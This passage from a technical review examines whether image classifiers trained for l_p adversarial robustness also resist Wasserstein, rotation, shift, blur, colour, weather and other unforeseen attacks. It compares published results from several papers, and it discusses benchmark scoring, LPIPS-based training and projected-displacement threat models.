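The robustness curves that Scionis and colleagues recommend would help here, but separate curves for each norm don't show whether the same images resist attack under all of them. If researchers also published the distance recorded for each image under each norm, anyone could estimate union accuracy for any combination of budgets.

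## Does robustness carry over to moved pixels, rotations, blur and other changes?

Comparing the sizes of l_p balls answers some questions about transfer between l_p norms, but almost none about transfer to these other changes. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) reports that scaling, rotating and shifting the CIFAR-10 test images moved every one of them outside the usual l_p budgets, although the results looked very similar to the originals. Any protection that l_p training gives against such changes is therefore a by-product, and researchers have to measure it.

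### From l_inf to Wasserstein changes

Wong and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network from their earlier work at a Wasserstein radius of 0.1. The network had been trained to be provably robust to l_inf changes of up to 2/255, and its accuracy fell from 66% to 61%. The same attack cut a standard network's accuracy from 94.7% to 3%.

The l_inf certificate accounts for almost none of this. For an average CIFAR-10 image, a Wasserstein ball fits inside the l_inf ball of radius 2/255 only if its radius is below about 0.000005, and the tested radius was nearly 20,000 times larger.

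On MNIST, the attack fooled a standard network on half of the digits at a radius of 0.5 and on 94% at a radius of 1. Rounding every pixel to black or white first, a common defence on MNIST, helped only slightly. A network certified for l_inf changes of up to 0.1 failed as often only at a considerably larger radius, though its accuracy also eventually reached zero.

The two CIFAR-10 networks are not closely matched, because the certified one has a smaller architecture and is 28 percentage points less accurate before any alteration. At a radius of 0.01, the standard network still labelled about 75% of the images correctly, more than the certified network managed on unaltered images. The certified network was ahead only at larger radii.

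A bigger problem is that the 61% comes from the original Wasserstein attack, which left much of its budget unused, so it is only an upper bound on the network's robust accuracy. Wu and colleagues and Hu and colleagues built much stronger attacks, but neither group reports running one on the l_inf-certified network, and there appears to be no later retest.

Some of the transfer is probably real, because the weak attack broke the standard network, and the certified network can't have overfitted to an attack it never trained on. Hu and colleagues show their stronger attack fooling a network trained for l_2 robustness, but only on one ImageNet photograph, so their result doesn't establish a success rate.

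### From Wasserstein changes to shifts, rotations and blurs

Wu and colleagues describe the Wasserstein threat model as a looser version of spatial transformation, because it lets an attacker split a pixel's brightness as well as move it. A network trained against this looser threat model might therefore also handle ordinary shifts and rotations. Hu and colleagues tested this by applying the same transformations to every image, so no attacker chose the worst one. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a standard network and of one trained on their Wasserstein attack.

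| Change | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, Wasserstein | MNIST, standard | MNIST, Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8 | 84.4 | 98.9 | 92.8 |
| Shift by 10% of the width | 94.5 | 84.0 | 85.8 | 82.3 |
| Shift by 20% | 93.6 | 81.7 | 48.3 | 49.3 |
| Rotation by 10° | 86.6 | 81.3 | 97.7 | 88.7 |
| Rotation by 20° | 64.1 | 70.6 | 91.9 | 79.1 |
| Blur, 3 pixels wide | 35.1 | 69.5 | 98.6 | 88.0 |
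| Blur, 5 pixels wide | 17.8 | 35.1 | 93.1 | 75.1 |
| Blur, 7 pixels wide | 15.4 | 24.7 | 62.4 | 58.4 |

On CIFAR-10, Wasserstein training nearly doubled accuracy under the mildest blur and added 6.5 points under the largest rotation. It lowered accuracy by about ten points under the smaller shifts and 12 under the largest, but shifts barely affected the standard network, so there was little room for improvement. On MNIST, the Wasserstein-trained network was less accurate than the standard one in every test except the largest shift, where it was one point more accurate.

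Hu and colleagues count only the blur on CIFAR-10 as a success. That success may come from the entropy term in their attack, which slightly blurs the training images. They didn't compare their network with one trained on blurred images, a comparison that would show whether the Wasserstein attack adds anything beyond blur.

They offer two explanations for the poor results elsewhere. The first is that adversarial training doesn't yet protect a large enough radius. On this view, better defences would also provide the missing robustness.

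Their second explanation is that the threat model is too broad. A defender who knows that rotations are coming can train on rotated images, which works well but only for rotations. A Wasserstein ball requires no such knowledge, but it includes so many unnatural changes that defending all of it is hard. The smoothness condition that Hu and colleagues suggest would limit how much the movement varies across the image. For a transport plan Π with a total mass of 1, it caps

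(sum of Π_ij · squared distance from i to j) − (squared length of the average movement)

In a pure shift, every unit of brightness moves the same way, so the expression is zero however long the shift is. In a rotation about the centre, opposite sides of the image move in opposite directions, so the average movement is close to zero. The cap would therefore favour shifts over rotations of similar transport cost. It also makes the allowed set non-convex, so Hu and colleagues mention the cruder alternative of filtering fine detail out of the gradient at each step of the attack.

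### Rotations and shifts chosen by an attacker

A fixed rotation of 20° is a milder test than the worst rotation up to 30°. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) let the attacker pick any rotation up to 30° and a shift of up to about 10% of the image size in each direction. The attacker chooses only three numbers, the angle and the two shifts, so the researchers could try a grid of 775 combinations on every image. They counted the network as correct on an image only if it classified all 775 versions correctly.

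| Network | Unaltered | One random change | Worst shift | Worst rotation | Worst of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.6% | 60.9% | 66.2% | 24.7% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, trained for l_inf | 80.2% | 58.3% | 59.0% | 21.0% | 6.0% |
| MNIST, standard | 99.3% | 94.2% | 89.8% | 71.0% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, trained for l_inf | 98.7% | 88.0% | 34.1% | 72.0% | 1.2% |

On CIFAR-10, l_inf training raised accuracy against the full attack by about three points, but networks trained with and without it were both almost useless. On MNIST, it clearly reduced robustness to shifts, lowering accuracy from 89.8% to 34.1%, but barely changed accuracy under rotations alone.

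On MNIST, the l_inf-trained network did worse than the standard one under grid search, but a gradient attack would have hidden this. When Engstrom and colleagues searched for the worst rotation and shift with 200 gradient steps, the l_inf network scored 81.2% and the standard one 79.8%, so l_inf training appeared to help slightly. Plots of the loss show many low peaks and flat stretches as the angle and shift vary, and a gradient search gets stuck on them. On CIFAR-10, trying ten random rotations and shifts per image cut the standard network's accuracy to 20.1%, compared with 62.7% under the gradient search.

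Engstrom and colleagues also checked whether the networks failed only because shifting cut off part of the image. They put a black border around each CIFAR-10 image so that nothing could leave the frame, and trained a standard network on the bordered images. Its accuracy still fell from 91.8% to 6.6%.

Training directly on the transformations works much better than relying on robustness to transfer from l_inf training. Engstrom and colleagues used no l_inf training. For each training image, they drew ten random rotations and shifts and trained on the one with the highest loss. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the full grid rose from 2.8% to 69.2%, and clean accuracy fell by only 1.3 points. They then classified each image by a vote over several randomly transformed copies. Together with a slightly wider range of transformations in training, this raised accuracy under the grid to 82%. The same two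 measures raised ImageNet accuracy from 31% to 56%.

Attacks that combined a rotation and shift with an l_inf change lowered accuracy by roughly the sum of the drops that each caused alone. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that robustness to l_inf changes is largely independent of robustness to rotations and shifts. This fits their CIFAR-10 results but not their MNIST network, which l_inf training made more vulnerable to shifts.

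### Colour and texture

Bhattad and colleagues used a colouring network to build an attack that shows how much freedom an attacker has outside the l_p balls. The network takes a grey version of the photograph and a few hints about the right colour at particular points. The attack adjusts the hints' values and positions until the classifier returns a chosen wrong label. To keep the result believable, it first finds regions where the network predicts the colour with high confidence, such as grey roads, and takes its starting hints from the true colours there. It leaves regions that could plausibly be any colour, such as umbrellas, free to change.

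With 50 hints, the colour attack made standard ImageNet networks of three designs predict the chosen label at least 99.7% of the time. The texture attack succeeded at least 98% of the time. After an unconstrained version of the colour attack turned the road blue in a photograph of a car, a classifier labelled the image as a tench, a kind of fish. Bhattad and colleagues found that classifiers associate some classes with the colours common in photographs of those classes.

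They report that both attacks also work against an adversarially trained network. This is unsurprising, since l_p training at the usual budgets doesn't include large, smooth changes of colour. It may still give some protection against smaller ones.

### Tests built from unseen attacks

Testing one new kind of change at a time has an obvious weakness, because defenders soon train on it. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, give the example of advertisers who alter the pixels in their advertisements to get past ad blockers trained on the previous generation. They built a test from six attacks that defenders are asked not to train on:

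- an l_1 attack;
- an elastic attack, which warps the image by moving pixels smoothly;
- a JPEG attack, which alters the frequency values that a compressed image file stores;
- fog, snow and a striped pattern called Gabor noise, each with settings chosen to mislead the classifier.

Ordinary corruption tests add random fog or snow, while the weather attacks choose the fog or snow to fool the classifier. Random versions of these attacks had little effect on classifiers, and light snow with well-chosen flakes did more damage than heavy random snow. A good score on random corruptions is therefore weak evidence of robustness against an attacker who can choose the fog or snow.

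Raw accuracies under such different attacks can't be averaged sensibly, because one attack may simply be stronger than another. Kang and colleagues therefore compare each score with what direct training achieves:

1. They choose six strengths for each attack, from barely harmful to very damaging.
2. At each strength, they find the best accuracy that a standard design reaches when it trains on that same attack.
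3. They add up the tested network's accuracy over the six strengths, divide by the sum of those best accuracies, and multiply by 100.

A score of 50 means the network keeps half as much accuracy as one trained against that attack. The score for unforeseen attacks is the average over the six attacks. Testing at several strengths matters because weak attacks can make a network look more robust than it is. One network trained against l_2 attacks seemed to resist small elastic warps well but failed against large ones.

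The table gives some results on ImageNet-100, with l_2 budgets converted to the 0–1 pixel scale.

| Training | Clean accuracy | l_inf score | Unforeseen score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| l_inf 1/255 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| l_inf 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| l_inf 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| l_inf 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| l_2 4.7 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 46.8 |
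| l_2 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Kang and colleagues conclude that existing defences provide little robustness to unforeseen attacks, but their results are better than that suggests. Training at an l_inf budget of 4/255 tripled the score for unforeseen attacks and lowered clean accuracy by less than three points. Even so, the network's accuracy under these attacks was well under half of what training directly against them achieved. One of the six attacks is also an l_p attack, so the score doesn't purely measure transfer to other kinds of change.

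The l_inf column becomes misleading at large budgets. Between 8/255 and 32/255, the l_inf score rose by 5.5 points while the unforeseen score fell by more than ten points. The l_2 network at 4.7 also beat the l_inf network at 8/255 on both clean accuracy and unforeseen attacks, despite its lower l_inf score. Ranking these networks by l_inf score alone would put them in the wrong order for anyone worried about fog or warping.

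MultiRobustBench, a later leaderboard from Dai and colleagues, also tests many attacks at many strengths. Its defended networks had improved in average accuracy across all the attacks, but every one of them did worse than random guessing under the single worst attack. This is partly because the benchmark includes very strong attacks, but it still shows that average accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy under the attack an opponent would choose.

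### Training within an LPIPS bound

A defender can train on a single set of images broad enough to cover many attacks, instead of collecting more attacks. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, used all images within a fixed LPIPS distance of the original. As with an l_p ball, an attack searches the set for the image with the highest loss, and the network learns to give that image the original label. They tested the network on attacks left out of training, including spatial and colour changes, and reported better accuracy against the whole collection than earlier defences achieved.

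This is the most direct evidence that a broader threat model can produce broader robustness. For this to work, the LPIPS ball must contain useful training examples of many kinds, but LPIPS doesn't have to match human vision perfectly.

The method has two weak points. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* points out that an LPIPS ball isn't convex, so an attack can only approximate the projection back onto it, and usually slowly. The early Wasserstein work showed that a rough projection can badly distort both training and testing. LPIPS can also be attacked, so its ball can contain images that look nothing like the original, and training would then give those images the wrong label.

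### Budgets that depend on direction and place

An l_p budget treats every direction alike and is the same for every image. Adding noise to a photograph can use as much of the budget as gradually turning it into a photograph of something else, although only the second risks changing the correct label. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* proposes projected displacement, a threat model intended to count only the second kind of change against the budget.

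They call a direction unsafe if moving far enough along it leads to an image with a different correct label. In practice, they take the directions from the image x to stored training images of other classes. For ImageNet, they store 50 images per class, which gives almost 50,000 unsafe directions for each x. The size of a change δ is then

the largest value, over all unsafe directions u, of max(δ · u, 0) / (half the distance to the stored image in direction u)

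Here δ · u is how far the change goes in direction u. Suppose a stored image of another class is 100 units away in Euclidean distance. A change of length 40 straight towards it has size 40/50, or 0.8. A change of the same length has size 0.4 if it is at 60° to that direction, and 0 if it is at a right angle or points away. Random noise is nearly at right angles to any particular direction, so even strong noise has a small size.

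For a fixed image and budget, the allowed set is convex because each unsafe direction rules out everything beyond a flat boundary, so existing attacks can work with it. Users can also add information about the task, such as a mask marking the object in the photograph, so that changes to the background count as zero. In one picture, the mask reduced the measured size of damage to the background from 1.4 to 0 and raised that of damage to the object from 0.68 to 1.78.

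The developers of projected displacement compared it with l_inf on 150 common corruptions, such as blur, noise, compression and snow, each applied to 5,000 ImageNet images. No l_inf budget could include most of the corruptions without also including changes from one class to another. For example, strong noise, motion blur and a shift in saturation all had an l_inf size of 240/255 on an image of a rose hip, but left the fruit recognisable. Such a budget did exist for projected displacement and for DreamSim, a newer learned measure of visual similarity, although both still gave a large size to the most severe weather and digital corruptions.

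This test was fairly easy because the label-changing examples replaced one whole photograph with another, and the measure is built from directions of exactly that kind. An attacker could draw a new stroke on a digit without moving far towards any stored image. Tramèr and colleagues made label-changing images of this sort for MNIST, and testing on such images would be much more informative.

There is also a theoretical guarantee that a perfectly correct classifier is robust at a budget of 1, but it applies only to an ideal version of the measure, which requires knowing where the correct label changes in every direction. Anyone who knew this could already classify images correctly. Tramèr and colleagues proved that the same difficulty arises for any distance that always agrees with people.

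The developers then rescored six robust ImageNet networks from RobustBench. They started with an l_inf budget of 16/255 and removed changes that were too large in projected displacement:

| Network | l_inf only | With both limits |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 25% | 32% |
| Swin-B | 12% | 21% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 10% | 19% |
| ConvNeXt-B with overlapping first layers | 9% | 19% |
| ViT-S with overlapping first layers | 5% | 13% |
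| XCiT-L12 | 4% | 17% |

They read the higher scores as a sign that the new limit removes unsafe changes. But shrinking the perturbation set can never lower true robust accuracy, whichever changes it removes. The attack also applied the new limit only through a projection at the end of its search, so it probably missed some errors. XCiT-L12 gained the most, moving from last place to fifth, but confirming that would require an attack designed for both limits. As written, the test also applies 16/255 to both measures, which would cap projected displacement at about 0.06, far below the budget of 1 that the theory recommends.

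### Is l_p robustness a useful first requirement?

Carlini and colleagues defend l_p tests by arguing that a classifier that fails them will almost certainly fail against realistic changes too. Attacks on standard CIFAR-10 networks support this. The networks that fail under small l_inf changes also fail under Wasserstein changes and under rotations and shifts chosen by an attacker.

The case for l_p robustness is weaker when nobody has chosen the changes to do harm. Hu and colleagues shifted every image by a fifth of its width, and a standard CIFAR-10 network lost only about one point of accuracy. If shifts were the only concern, a robust network with much lower clean accuracy would be a poor replacement. Some other kinds of change don't require l_p robustness either. Engstrom and colleagues achieved strong results on rotations without any l_inf training.

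Borji argues that focusing on small budgets has led the field to the wrong models. He thinks this work has produced valuable insights, but he wants classifiers tested on every change that preserves the correct label, including rotation, scaling, blur and occlusion. He would plot accuracy against the size of the change, well past the point where people notice it. The plot would reveal failures that small-budget tests miss, such as a classifier that is perfect up to the limit of visibility but fails just beyond it.

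His definition again requires the human judge that the ε-ball was meant to replace, since someone has to decide which changes preserve the label. This is a small obstacle for many natural changes, because we know without checking each photograph that a truck rotated by 10° is still a truck, but it remains a serious one for changes that an attacker optimises freely.

Kang and colleagues found that training with an l_inf budget of up to about 4/255 improved robustness to both l_inf and unforeseen attacks. Beyond 8/255, l_inf robustness kept improving, but robustness to the other attacks fell. On MNIST, where the usual budget is far larger, l_inf training cut accuracy under rotations and shifts from 26.0% to 1.2%. Someone who expects rotated or blurred images should test on those directly, with a grid search if the change has only a few parameters, and treat the l_p score as a separate result.
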